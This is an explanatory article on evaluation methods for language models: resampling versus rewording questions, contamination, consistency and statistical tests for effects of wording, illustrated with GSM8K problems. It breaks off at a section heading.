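# Testing whether a language model has learned a concept: rewording the question or resampling the answer

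## The two tests and the terms they use

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to continue any text it is given. These models answer many school mathematics questions correctly, but researchers disagree about what the correct answers show. A model that solves a problem about "half as many" may have learned the concept of halving, or it may have learned what such problems look like and which answer tends to follow. Two inexpensive tests can help investigate this. A tester can ask the same question several times and collect the answers, or reword the question and check whether the answer stays right.

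*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad comparison of models on many tasks, includes this sample problem, slightly shortened here: In April Natalia sold 48 clips. In May she sold half as many. How many clips did she sell in total? She sold 24 clips in May, so the total is 48 + 24 = 72.

Resampling means sending this exact text to the model several times, each time in a fresh conversation. Suppose five tries give 72, 72, 24, 72 and 72. The 24 is May's sales without April's, which is an easy mistake to make. The question was the same each time, so the mistake came from the randomness in how the model generates text.

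Rewording means changing how the question is phrased or laid out while its meaning and its correct answer stay the same. The tester might write five versions and ask each of them once, again with invented answers:

1. Natalia sold 48 clips in April and half that number in May. What was her total? (72)
2. How many clips did Natalia sell in April and May combined, if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May? (72)
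3. April: 48 clips sold. May: half as many. Total for both months? (72)
4. Natalia's April sales came to 48 clips, and her May sales to half her April figure. Find the sum. (24)
5. After selling 48 clips in April, Natalia sold half as many in May. How many is that in all? (72)

The model again gets four out of five right, but the single 24 is harder to interpret this time. The phrase "half her April figure" may have confused the model, or the error may have been random, as before, and a second try at version 4 might have given 72. With only one answer per version, we can't tell which.

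### How a model generates an answer

The randomness has a precise source. A model writes in tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. At each step it computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them. The software around the model turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text, and starts again with the longer text. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, give the standard formula for the probability of token i:

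p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the token's raw score, the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which the tester can usually choose. Suppose the model has already written "Altogether Natalia sold" and only three tokens could come next: 72 with a score of 2, 24 with a score of 1, and 96 with a score of 0. A temperature of 1 leaves the scores unchanged, while a temperature of 0.5 doubles them, which widens the gaps between them.

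| Next token | Raw score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 2 | 0.665 | 0.867 |
| 24 | 1 | 0.245 | 0.117 |
| 96 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.016 |

The model's scores are the same in both columns, but a tester who draws a hundred answers can expect about 67 correct ones at the higher temperature and about 87 at the lower. So a resampling result means little unless the temperature is known. Aboulalaâ (2026) also points out in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that a high probability marks text as typical, which doesn't guarantee that it is true.

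Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token instead of drawing one. In the example, that token is 72 at either temperature. Testers usually request greedy decoding by setting the temperature to 0. The formula would then divide by zero, so most software treats 0 as an instruction to decode greedily, or nearly so.

Greedy decoding should give the same answer every time, but in practice it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this to rounding. Computers keep only so many digits of a number, so the order in which they add numbers can slightly change the sum. A server handles many users' requests in batches, and the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is, can affect that order. If two tokens are almost tied, the tiny difference in the sum can change which one is chosen. A study that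 reports "temperature 0" has therefore removed the deliberate randomness, but some variation may remain.

The three-token example leaves out the working that models mostly write before they give a number. Each token a model picks becomes part of the text it continues from, so a bad draw in the first line can spoil everything below it. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, found that once a solution went wrong, it soon became impossible to correct. Newer models can sometimes catch a mistake partway through, but they still generate each token from the ones before it.

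### The solve rate

The solve rate is the share of sampled answers to one exact wording that are correct. In the resampling test above, it was four out of five, or 80%. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) use this definition in *Paraphrase and Solve*, where they sampled 40 answers per wording at a temperature of 0.7.

The number of draws limits how finely a tester can measure the solve rate. Five draws can only give 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%, while forty draws give results in steps of 2.5 percentage points. The true solve rate is the percentage the results would approach if the tester kept drawing indefinitely, and a result of four out of five is compatible with a wide range of true rates.

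A solve rate depends on the problem's wording and the temperature as well as on the model, so "the model's solve rate on the Natalia problem" is incomplete unless both are specified. The term also has an older, looser use. When Cobbe and colleagues refer to an 80% solve rate, they mean that a model gets 80% of a set of problems right, with a single answer to each. A model could reach that figure by solving four fifths of the problems every time and the rest never, or by solving every problem four times in five, and a single run through the set cannot distinguish between these cases.

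### Six ways to change a question

Researchers have changed the question in ways that go well beyond rewording. The table shows six kinds of change to the Natalia problem, ordered by how much each alters the task.

| Change | Example | Correct answer | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | Each sentence on its own line, with "Question:" before the last | 72 | Halve, then add |
| Paraphrase | "Natalia sold 48 clips in April and half that number in May. What was her total?" | 72 | Halve, then add |
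| Names | Natalia becomes Omar, and the clips become stamps | 72 | Halve, then add |
| Numbers | 48 becomes 62 | 93 | Halve, then add |
| Added distractor | "Six of the clips she sold in April were blue." | 72 | Halve, then add |
| Changed condition | "In April Natalia sold 48 clips, half as many as in May." | 144 | Double, then add |

Only layout changes, paraphrases and name swaps leave the question the same. Replacing Natalia with Omar changes who the story is about, but no step of the solution depends on the name, so the swap counts as a rewording.

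A value change replaces the numbers in a problem, which changes the answer but not the method. This is mostly harmless, but it can introduce other differences. If the tester had chosen 47 instead of 62, Natalia would have sold 23 and a half clips in May, and a model that had trouble with half a clip would not have shown that it can't halve a number.

A distractor is an added statement that is not meant to affect the answer. Like a rewording, it should leave both the answer and the method unchanged, but the reader also has to decide whether the added statement matters, which isn't always trivial. *GSM-Plus* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2024) takes a problem about Janet, who sells her ducks' eggs, and adds that she feeds two eggs to her parrot and that a neighbour gives her two to replace them. The answer stays the same only because the two new facts cancel out. GPT-4, which drafted the variants,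 sometimes produced "distractors" that did affect the answer, and human annotators had to correct almost 19% of all the variants it drafted.

A condition change alters which method is correct, and a small edit to the problem can be enough. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) includes a problem in which ten people sit at a round table and three are picked at random. The original task is to find the probability that the three are sitting side by side. There are 120 possible trios and 10 of them are neighbours, so the probability is 1/12. In the changed version, the three present in a fixed order, and the second presenter must be sitting next to both the first and the third. Order now matters, so there are 720 ordered trios, 20 of which qualify, and the probability is 1/36.

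The amount of text that changes is a poor guide to how much the task changes. A paraphrase can replace nearly every word and leave the task the same. Huang and colleagues tested how closely their edited problems resembled the originals by using each one as a search query among all 279 originals. The search ranked the right original first almost every time, and nearly as reliably for changed conditions as for milder edits such as new numbers. A reader who skims, or a model that relies on resemblance, could easily mistake an edited problem for its original.

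Published studies tend to call all six kinds of change "perturbations", which hides the difference between keeping a question and replacing it. GSM-Plus applies eight perturbations to each of its problems. The original answer to the problem about Janet's eggs is 18 dollars, and the paraphrase and the parrot leave it at 18. Changing the numbers makes it 27, adding a use for two of the eggs makes it 14, and reversing the problem to give her income and ask for the price of an egg makes it 2. Another version leaves out the number of eggs, so the right response is to say that the problem can't be solved. In total, six of the eight perturbations change the answer or leave the problem without one. In *GSM-Plus-BN*, a Bangla version of the set, Paul, Karim and colleagues (2026) describe the English original as a test of "linguistic perturbations", a term that fits little besides the paraphrase. Huang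 and colleagues distinguish "simple" from "hard" perturbations, but even their simple ones all change the answer. An average score over "perturbed" problems can therefore mix failures to recognise the same question with failures to solve a different one.

### GSM8K and contamination

The Natalia problem and the one about Janet's eggs both come from GSM8K (for "grade school math"), a set of about 8,500 problems that Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI paid people to write and released in 2021. Each problem takes two to eight steps of addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve all of them. The writers avoided basing many problems on the same template. After checking, the team estimated that fewer than 2% of the problems contained an error serious enough to break them. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) lists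 7,473 problems for training models and 1,319 for testing them.

Researchers who study rewording and resampling keep using GSM8K because its problems are easy to mark and change. Each answer is a number, so a program can mark thousands of attempts. The mathematics is elementary, so a model is unlikely to fail because its training left out a theorem. Each problem is a little story with names and quantities that anyone can swap. GSM8K is now much less useful as an ordinary test (GPT-4 already scored 93% when Li and colleagues ran it), but developers and evaluators still use it. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) includes it among its tests.

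The benchmark's popularity also creates a problem, because its questions and solutions have been on the open internet for years and models learn from text gathered there. Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) also counts paraphrases, translations and discussions of the questions. It lists the usual routes: a web crawl picks up the benchmark's files, a blog post or teaching material explains the solutions, someone assembles practice data that resembles the test, or a developer deliberately includes the questions to improve a model's ranking.

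*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measures how much training on benchmark questions can inflate a score. The researchers trained one copy of a small model on 15,000 unrelated examples, and another on 10,000 such examples plus three repetitions of the complete questions from six benchmarks. The second copy averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% for the first. Contamination can therefore raise a score substantially and still leave it far from perfect. On the 2025 edition of AIME, a hard American mathematics competition, the contaminated copy got only 40% of the questions right, even though it had trained on them.

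Developers try to filter test questions out of their training data. For *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open-source models, the developers searched the training data for any run of eight tokens that also occurred in a benchmark question, and found matches in at most 0.026% of the documents in any one part of the data. For GSM8K, they searched only for the test problems. This kind of search catches copies but misses a paraphrase that never repeats eight tokens in a row. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) warns that paraphrases, fragments of solutions and machine-written practice material can remain even after developers remove every exact copy.

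Definitions of contamination also differ. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) extends the term to training data that merely comes from the same source as the test, such as the other half of a randomly split benchmark. By that definition, the 7,473 GSM8K training problems would contaminate a model, although Cobbe and colleagues published them for training. The Natalia problem is one of them. It is a convenient illustration but would make a bad test item, because a model may well have seen it with its answer.

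Outsiders can seldom check whether a model saw the benchmark questions in training, because most leading developers do not release their training data. *Test of Time* (2025) describes the common workaround, which is to write variants of the questions and see whether the model's score falls. Mirzadeh and colleagues did this with new names and numbers, and concluded that current models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and do not genuinely reason. Researchers dispute whether such a fall shows that a model lacks the concept, or whether it could equally result from chance in the sampling, harder arithmetic or an edit that changed the problem. If the model's answers hold steady, it may have learned the concept, or it may have learned something narrower that is enough to pass the test.

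## What each test can and cannot show about a learned concept

Resampling and rewording both measure consistency. In both tests, the tester assumes that a model which has learned a concept will keep giving the same answer, whether the same text is repeated (resampling) or only the phrasing changes (rewording).

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) stated the assumption behind resampling in *SelfCheckGPT*. If a model learned about a concept in training, its sampled answers should be similar and agree on the facts. If the model is making up facts, the samples should diverge and may contradict each other. For example, after "Lionel Messi is a", the model likely gives "footballer" a high probability and "carpenter" a low one, so the samples will mostly agree. After "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally probable, so the samples will vary.

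Researchers tested whether resampling can detect false statements by having GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style articles about people. For each article, they sampled another 20 versions at a temperature of 1 and checked every sentence of the original against them. Annotators found false information in 73% of the 1,908 sentences, and disagreement among the samples identified these sentences better than measures based on the model's token probabilities.

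In that study, a "concept" is the subject of an article. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) use the word for a set of rules that sorts cases, such as the rules that make a poem a haiku. They exclude single facts, such as the year Abraham Lincoln was born. Halving is a concept in their sense. Agreement between samples may be a good sign that a model knows someone's biography but a poorer sign that it has grasped a rule.

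Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, call a model consistent if it doesn't contradict itself when a prompt for a fact is reworded. A model that completes "Seinfeld originally aired on" with NBC and "Seinfeld premiered on" with ABC is inconsistent. The researchers wrote and collected 328 phrasings for 38 relations, such as where a person was born. They measured consistency only on relations with a single right answer, because a model that names Albania as a neighbour of Greece in one wording and Bulgaria in another is right both times. They tested BERT and its relatives, which fill in blanks, and always took the top-ranked answer from a list of candidates. No answer was drawn at random, so any disagreement came from the wording.

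The definition of consistency does not require correct answers, and Elazar and colleagues measure correctness separately. We still need to check whether a model can be consistent without having the concept, or have the concept without being consistent.

### Consistency without the concept

Here are five things a model might have learned from problems like the one about Natalia's clips, and how each would show up in the two tests.

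| What the model has learned | Same answer when resampled | Same answer when reworded | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact text and its answer | Yes | Often not | On the original wording |
| A link from "Natalia", "clips" and 48 to 72 | Yes | Yes, if those details stay | Yes, if those details stay |
| A firm misconception | Yes | Yes | No |
| One answer for everything | Yes | Yes | By luck |
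| The concept, with occasional slips | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly |

A model that has memorised the problem can answer 72 every time without halving anything. Resampling can't expose this, because every sample starts from the same text that triggers the memory. Rewording the question can expose it if the memory depends on the exact wording. But the model may instead have linked the answer to a few distinctive details, which a paraphrase normally keeps. Swapping the names removes some of those details, and changing the numbers makes the memorised answer wrong.

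A misconception can persist through both resampling and rewording. Suppose a model has learned that the answer to any question containing "half as many" is the smaller amount. It will give that amount in every sample and every wording. A wrong answer repeated in every sample is called a self-consistent error, and researchers have measured how often models make them. In an example of rewording from Elazar and colleagues, one version of BERT named Microsoft as the maker of Yahoo! Messenger in all three phrasings shown, even though the product's name contains the right answer.

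A tester who knows that the answer to the Natalia problem is 72 would immediately notice if the model kept giving a wrong one. But Manakul and colleagues designed their method for use without an answer key, and in that case it can't distinguish a firm misconception from knowledge.

A model may also give the same answer in every sample when the evidence supports more than one. In one experiment included in *CogGym* (2026), a comparison of human and machine cognition, people saw the numbers 15, 39 and 35 from an unknown program and judged whether 41 was likely to come next. Only 18% of the 11 participants thought so. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 each answered yes in all ten runs, because all the numbers were odd. That rule fits the numbers, so the answer isn't really a mistake. People seem to have hedged between it and the idea that the program tended to produce numbers in the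 teens and thirties. The thirty identical answers were clearly no sign that the models were generalising as people do. However, the example comes from a list of the worst disagreements between people and models, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

The most extreme case is a model that ignores who or what the question is about. Elazar and colleagues included a baseline like this, which always gives the most common answer for a relation. It was 100% consistent and 23.1% accurate. A test that only checks whether answers stay the same cannot detect this problem, however many wordings the tester writes.

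Real models can have a milder version of the problem. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, gave five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, thousands of definitions from an international standard and asked whether each was correct. They had falsified half of the definitions by deleting a phrase or replacing key terms. Most of the models caught the false definitions with high accuracy, but they also rejected many of the correct ones, which showed a bias toward answering "incorrect". If the researchers had used only falsified definitions and reworded each one ten times, this bias would have produced excellent scores that looked like understanding.

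*Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (2023) argues that if fluent speakers rely on certain properties of language to do a task, their performance should depend on those properties and not on others. Rewording a question checks only that irrelevant properties have no effect. To check that relevant properties do have an effect, a tester also needs to change the question in ways that change its right answer.

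Consistent answers across phrasings are some evidence that a model knows a fact. When BERT-large got a fact right in at least one phrasing, its answers agreed across 65.2% of pairs of phrasings, compared with 48.1% for facts it never got right. That difference is far too small for anyone to conclude from a single consistent answer that the model knows the fact.

A more accurate model can even be less consistent. Elazar and colleagues tested versions of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, trained on different amounts of text. The version trained on ten million tokens was more accurate than the one trained on one million (17.3% versus 11.2%) but less consistent (29.8% versus 37.1%). The one-million version was also a smaller model, which may have affected the results. On reasoning problems, *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (2024) found that accuracy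 and consistency rose together as RoBERTa models got more training data.

### The concept without consistent answers

Cognitive scientists separate competence, the knowledge someone has, from performance, what that person does on a particular occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky drew this distinction in 1965. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) illustrates it with two students, one who lacks the knowledge but passes a test by cheating, and one who has the knowledge but fails because of nerves. Psychologists studying people worry about both cases, but researchers studying language models worry almost exclusively about the first. *Representation in large language models* (2025) makes the related criticism that evaluations often treat a good score as enough to establish competence and a bad one as enough to rule it out.

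A language model can know something and still answer wrongly. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), following the philosophers Millière and Rathkopf, lists several possible reasons, including extra demands that the task makes, limits on computation, and interference between mechanisms inside the model. For example, a model may receive the word "strawberry" as the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters. If it then miscounts the letters, the failure has more to do with how it receives the word than with whether it knows how to count.

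Arithmetic slips alone can make a competent model look unreliable. Suppose a model always chooses the right method and carries out each step correctly 97% of the time, with independent errors. It would solve 94% of two-step problems but only 78% of eight-step problems, and GSM8K contains both. A higher temperature can also lower the solve rate, as in the three-token example.

A model can also go wrong in reading the question or giving its answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a base model (one that has only learned to continue text) that couldn't answer a psychological test in the required format, though the probabilities it gave to possible continuations may have shown the relevant competence. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests generally looking for linguistic competence in those probabilities and treating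 the reply to a prompt as performance. Comparisons with people can also be unfair, because human participants often get instructions and practice trials while the model gets a bare question.

Inconsistent answers don't show that the model lacks the concept. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) argues that concluding otherwise assumes a mental ability is all or nothing, so that any clear shortfall from human performance proves the model lacks it.

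If every failure can be called a slip, no result can count against the model. Someone who blames a slip should therefore be able to say what else would follow from it. If Natalia's total is wrong because of the addition, the written working should halve 48 correctly to get 24 and then add wrongly. The error should disappear when a calculator does the adding, and it should also appear in problems that need addition but no halving. If the working gives half of 48 as 12, or the errors appear only where the text says "half as many", a slip in addition is a poor explanation.

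### Tests made for people

Teachers face the same difficulty and still learn a lot from a few questions. Mancoridis and colleagues think this is because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Somebody who believes a haiku's lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku, and a well-chosen question will reveal it.

Mancoridis and colleagues give a formal condition for when passing a test shows that someone has understood a concept. An interpretation of a concept is a function f that labels every relevant piece of text as valid or invalid, and f* is the correct interpretation. F_h is the set of interpretations that people can have, including mistaken ones. A keystone is a minimal set of questions that no interpretation in F_h except f* answers entirely correctly, so a person who passes must have understood the concept. The same inference holds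 for models if F_l, the set of interpretations that models can have, is the same as F_h. If models can also misunderstand the concept in ways that people never do, a model might pass the keystone and still have the concept wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested whether seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could use concepts they had defined correctly. The 32 concepts came from literature, game theory and psychology, and the models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The models then had to judge whether an example fitted the concept, produce their own example, or edit one. After a correct definition, they still failed 40% of the production tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. They also misjudged a little over a quarter of the examples, which the paper reports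 as a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means no better than guessing.

These rates would be more informative with a human group for comparison. A forum post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the study has no human baseline. This is a serious gap because the argument depends on the claim that no person who gives a good definition would then fail in these ways. Mancoridis and colleagues offer examples of failures they think a person would not make. When they required several correct judgements as well as the definition before crediting a model with the concept, performance on further questions improved only modestly. That result answers the worry that a definition is too easy a test, but it doesn't supply the missing human comparison. The post also halves all the published rates to undo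 the scaling, although the study describes scaling only where guessing would be right half the time.

In a separate experiment, Mancoridis and colleagues had a model produce an example, or a deliberate non-example, of a concept and then asked the same model in a fresh query whether the concept applied. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases and o3-mini in 1 or 2%. A model without a single stable idea of the concept would be expected to contradict itself in this way. Some of the contradictions could also be due to chance, because the test doesn't separate verdicts that would change if the model were asked again from those that wouldn't.

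The models are old and the rates may be out of date, but the condition about F_l and F_h doesn't depend on either. A pupil who solves all five versions of the Natalia problem can almost certainly halve a number, because it is hard to think of a human misunderstanding that would get all five right. Before concluding the same about a model, researchers have to rule out other explanations, such as a remembered link between 48 clips and the answer 72.

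### Separating wording from chance

The two tests do better on a narrower question, which is where a model's failures come from. Score each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let p_w be the true solve rate for wording w. Within-wording variance is the variation in correctness among answers sampled for one wording. It equals p_w(1 − p_w), which is zero when the model always succeeds or always fails and largest when it succeeds half the time. Between-wording variance is the variation in p_w from one wording to another. The law of total variance, a standard result in probability theory, adds the two:

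total variance = Var(p_w) + average of p_w(1 − p_w)

With answers scored 0 or 1, the total variance depends only on the average score, m. The between-wording part is the average of p_w² minus m², where p_w is the average score for wording w, and the within-wording part is m minus the average of p_w². Their sum is m − m², or m(1 − m). Two models with the same average score therefore have the same total variance, but the split between the two parts can differ.

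Suppose model A always solves four of the five wordings of the Natalia problem and never solves the fifth, while model B solves every wording 80% of the time.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True solve rates | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.8 for each |
| Average score | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Between-wording variance | 0.16 | 0 |
| Average within-wording variance | 0 | 0.16 |
| Total variance | 0.16 | 0.16 |

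For A, four of the solve rates are 0.2 above the average and one is 0.8 below it, so the between-wording variance is (4 × 0.04 + 0.64)/5 = 0.16. For B, the between-wording variance is zero, and the variance within each wording is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

If a tester samples ten answers to one of the wordings that A can solve, A scores 10 out of 10 and B averages 8 out of 10, so A looks like the model that has learned the concept. If the tester had picked the fifth wording instead, A would have scored 0 out of 10. Resampling one wording cannot show that the result depends on which wording the tester picked.

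Asking each wording once has the opposite weakness. A gets exactly 4 out of 5. B also averages 4 out of 5, but has about a 33% chance of getting all five right and a 41% chance of getting exactly four. When each model makes one mistake, the results don't show that A always fails on that wording while B failed by chance. A second round would help, because A would fail on the same wording again, while B would have only a 20% chance of failing on the one it missed before.

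It is still not obvious which model is more likely to have learned the concept. A may understand halving but fail on the phrase "half her April figure", or it may have learned only four familiar ways of asking. B may know the method but make arithmetic mistakes, or it may switch at random between a sound procedure and a faulty one. The tester can use the variances to decide what to check next. For A, that should be more questions written around the phrase that failed, while for B it makes more sense to read the working in the failed samples.

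*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) applies the same law to whole benchmarks, which vary the questions rather than the wording. When Wang compared pairs of models on the same questions, the noise from generating answers was usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. But Wang also counts changes in prompt format as generation noise. A tester interested in wording has to separate its effect from the randomness in generating answers, since otherwise A's result on the fifth wording and B's random failures would be counted as the same kind of noise.

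### Correcting for a limited number of samples

With limited samples, the measured solve rates vary by chance, which makes the wordings look more different than they are.

The size of the effect follows from the same law. Take K independent samples of each wording and let a_w be the share that are correct. In the long run a_w averages out at p_w. A single answer has variance p_w(1 − p_w), and averaging K independent answers divides this by K. Applying the law of total variance to a_w then gives:

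observed variance of the wording averages = between-wording variance + average of p_w(1 − p_w)/K

For B with K = 10, the between-wording variance is zero and the second term is 0.16/10 = 0.016, so the standard deviation is about 0.13, or 13 percentage points. The best and worst of five wordings will typically be nearly 30 points apart. A chart of these results would make B look sensitive to phrasing, even though the wording has no effect. For A, the second term is zero, so the observed variance stays at 0.16, a standard deviation of 40 points.

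To correct for this, the tester subtracts an estimate of the second term. The true p_w is unknown, and using a_w in its place makes the estimate slightly too small on average. Dividing a_w(1 − a_w) by K − 1 instead of K removes this bias. The formula is undefined when K = 1, which is consistent with the earlier finding that one answer per wording can't separate the two sources.

Suppose B's five wordings score 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100%. The sample variance of these shares, using a divisor of four, is 0.025. The average of a_w(1 − a_w) is 0.14, and dividing it by nine gives about 0.016. Subtracting this from 0.025 leaves an estimated between-wording variance of about 0.009, or a standard deviation of almost 10 points, when the true value is zero. The correction is right on average over many repetitions, but with only five wordings a single estimate can easily be off by this much. Sometimes the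 estimate is negative because the wordings differed less than expected from chance alone.

Only adding wordings reduces the uncertainty that comes from the tester's choice of wordings. If a tester draws W wordings at random from all the reasonable ways of asking and samples K answers to each, the variance of the overall score is the between-wording variance divided by W, plus the average within-wording variance divided by W × K. With fifty answers spread over five wordings, the standard deviation of the score is about 6 points for B and 18 points for a model like A. Drawing a thousand samples of each wording would leave A's figure at 18, because the uncertainty comes from which wordings the tester happened to choose.

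Sampling several answers to each of several wordings gives an estimate of each wording's solve rate and of how much of the variation is due to phrasing. It also shows whether failures cluster around a particular phrase. It doesn't show whether a perfect score comes from halving or from remembering the answer 72, because every answer is correct in both cases. Adding more paraphrases won't help with that, but a version in which Natalia sells 62 clips might.

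### A formal test for a change in the answers

Having found a difference between two wordings, a tester still has to decide whether it is bigger than chance would produce. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, developed a test for this, which they call distribution-based perturbation analysis. It compares answers with each other and needs no answer key, so it also works on free text such as medical advice. With ten answers per prompt, it goes like this:

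1. Draw ten answers to the original prompt and ten to the changed one.
2. Convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculate how similar the answers are in pairs. The ten original answers form 45 pairs among themselves. Matching every original answer with every answer to the changed prompt gives another 100.
3. Measure how far the 45 similarities differ, as a distribution, from the 100. Rauba and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and is zero when they are identical. The result is the effect size.
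4. Pool the twenty answers, deal them at random into two groups of ten, and repeat the second and third steps. Do this many times and count how often the shuffled groups differ at least as much as the real ones did. The p-value is (1 + that count)/(1 + the number of shuffles).

The 45 pairs show how much the model's answers vary when nothing has changed. Without them, any difference between an old answer and a new one might look like an effect of the new prompt.

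The shuffle assumes exchangeability, meaning that if the change to the prompt has no effect, all twenty answers come from the same distribution and it makes no difference which ten are labeled "original". If few shuffles produce a difference as large as the observed one, that is evidence of an effect. The test should shuffle the answers rather than the similarities, because each answer belongs to many pairs, so the similarities are not independent. Shuffling also takes much less compute than asking the model for new answers.

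A tester who compares several rewordings with the original has several chances of a false alarm. Rauba and colleagues suggest the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With four rewordings, the usual threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.0125, and detecting an effect of the same size takes more samples.

In their main demonstration, the researchers asked several models a health question and then added a role, such as "Act as a doctor" or "Act as a comedian". They expected the advice to stay the same for medical roles and change for the others. GPT-4's answers did not change significantly for any of the four medical roles. They changed significantly for the comedian and a reviewer of scientific papers, but not for a child or a robot from the future. The smaller models showed no clear pattern.

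A second demonstration comes closer to testing a concept because it includes changes that should affect the answer. The models recommended heart treatment for invented patients under British guidelines. Changing a patient's name should not affect the recommendation, but changing their cholesterol or diabetes status should if it moves them into another risk group. Rauba and colleagues counted how often the test found a shift in each case. A model that ignored its input would handle every name change correctly but fail when the patient's risk group changed. Which model did best depended on the false alarm rate they would accept. Phi-3 did best at 1% and Mistral-7B at 5%.

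Whether the test finds a significant effect depends on the embedding. None of the medical roles had a significant effect with the embedding that Rauba and colleagues used for most of their experiments, but all eight roles, including the doctor, did with each of three alternatives. The comedian and the child still had much larger effects than the doctor, so the ranking depended less on the embedding than significance did. A non-significant result means only that the test found no shift in meaning as the chosen embedding represents it, and with few samples the test may have missed one.

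The test also doesn't measure whether answers are correct. A model that wrongly answers 24 to both versions of the Natalia problem shows no shift, while one that correctly answers 72 to both may show a large shift if it explains the answer in a different style. When the answers are easy to mark, the tester can shuffle the marks instead of using embeddings. If B gets 9 out of 10 on one wording and 7 out of 10 on another, pooling gives 16 correct answers and 4 wrong ones. Of all the ways to deal these into two groups of ten, 58% produce a gap of at least two, so the result is no evidence of a wording effect. When A gets 10 out of 10 on the first wording and 0 out of 10 on the fifth, only 2 of the 184,756 possible deals produce a gap as large.

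## Studies that resample answers to an unchanged question

### Catching false statements

SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul and colleagues tried on GPT-3's articles about people, checks whether a sentence agrees with 20 resampled articles. The researchers compared five ways to do this. In the one that worked best, a language model reads the sentence alongside one sample at a time and answers whether the sample supports it. A yes counts as 0 and a no as 1, and the sentence's score is the average. If 15 of the 20 samples don't support the claim that someone was born in Leeds, the claim scores 0.75, and GPT-3 probably made it up.

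They then ranked all 1,908 sentences by score and checked whether the false ones were near the top. Their measure, the area under the precision–recall curve, is roughly the share of flagged sentences that are false, averaged as the tester flags more sentences. A random ranking would get 73.0, because 73% of the sentences were false. The best method based on GPT-3's token probabilities got 87.5, and SelfCheckGPT got 93.4. For whole articles, SelfCheckGPT's scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the human ratings, against 0.58 for token probabilities. SelfCheckGPT did nearly as well with four samples as with twenty.

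False sentences are fairly easy to flag when there are so many of them. In a harder version, the researchers excluded the 32 articles that GPT-3 had invented entirely and looked only for completely wrong sentences in the rest. SelfCheckGPT scored 53.2 on this version and a random ranking scored 29.7, which is a real but much weaker signal. Checking the sentences against the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, when one was available, worked better than checking them against samples (a correlation of 0.86).

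GPT-3 is long obsolete, but researchers still use the method. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) tests detectors that include a simple version of the method, which compares the wording of the samples.

### Voting over samples

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced self-consistency, a method that samples many worked solutions to the same problem from a model and returns the most common final answer. On GSM8K, Google's PaLM-540B got 56.5% of the problems right with greedy decoding and 74.4% with a vote over 40 solutions sampled at a temperature of 0.7. UL2-20B, a much weaker model, improved only from 4.1% to 7.3%.

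The method assumes that wrong solutions will scatter over different answers, because there are many ways to go wrong, while correct ones will reach the same number. Suppose a model answers 72 to the Natalia problem 80% of the time. A majority of five samples will then be right 94% of the time. If the model answers 72 only 40% of the time and its other answers scatter widely, 72 will still win the vote given enough samples. But if the other 60% are all 24, a vote of five will be right only 32% of the time, which is worse than a single try, and adding samples will lower that rate further.

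A voted score therefore differs from a solve rate, and it can hide large differences in reliability. In the work on benchmark noise, Sida Wang gives the example of two models that, on every question, are right 60% and 90% of the time. With enough votes, both score 100%.

Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the model's probability for that solution, adjusted for length. This made almost no difference (74.1%), because the model gave its right and wrong solutions about the same probability. The frequency of an answer was a better indicator of whether it was correct than the probability of any one solution.

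### Errors that never vary

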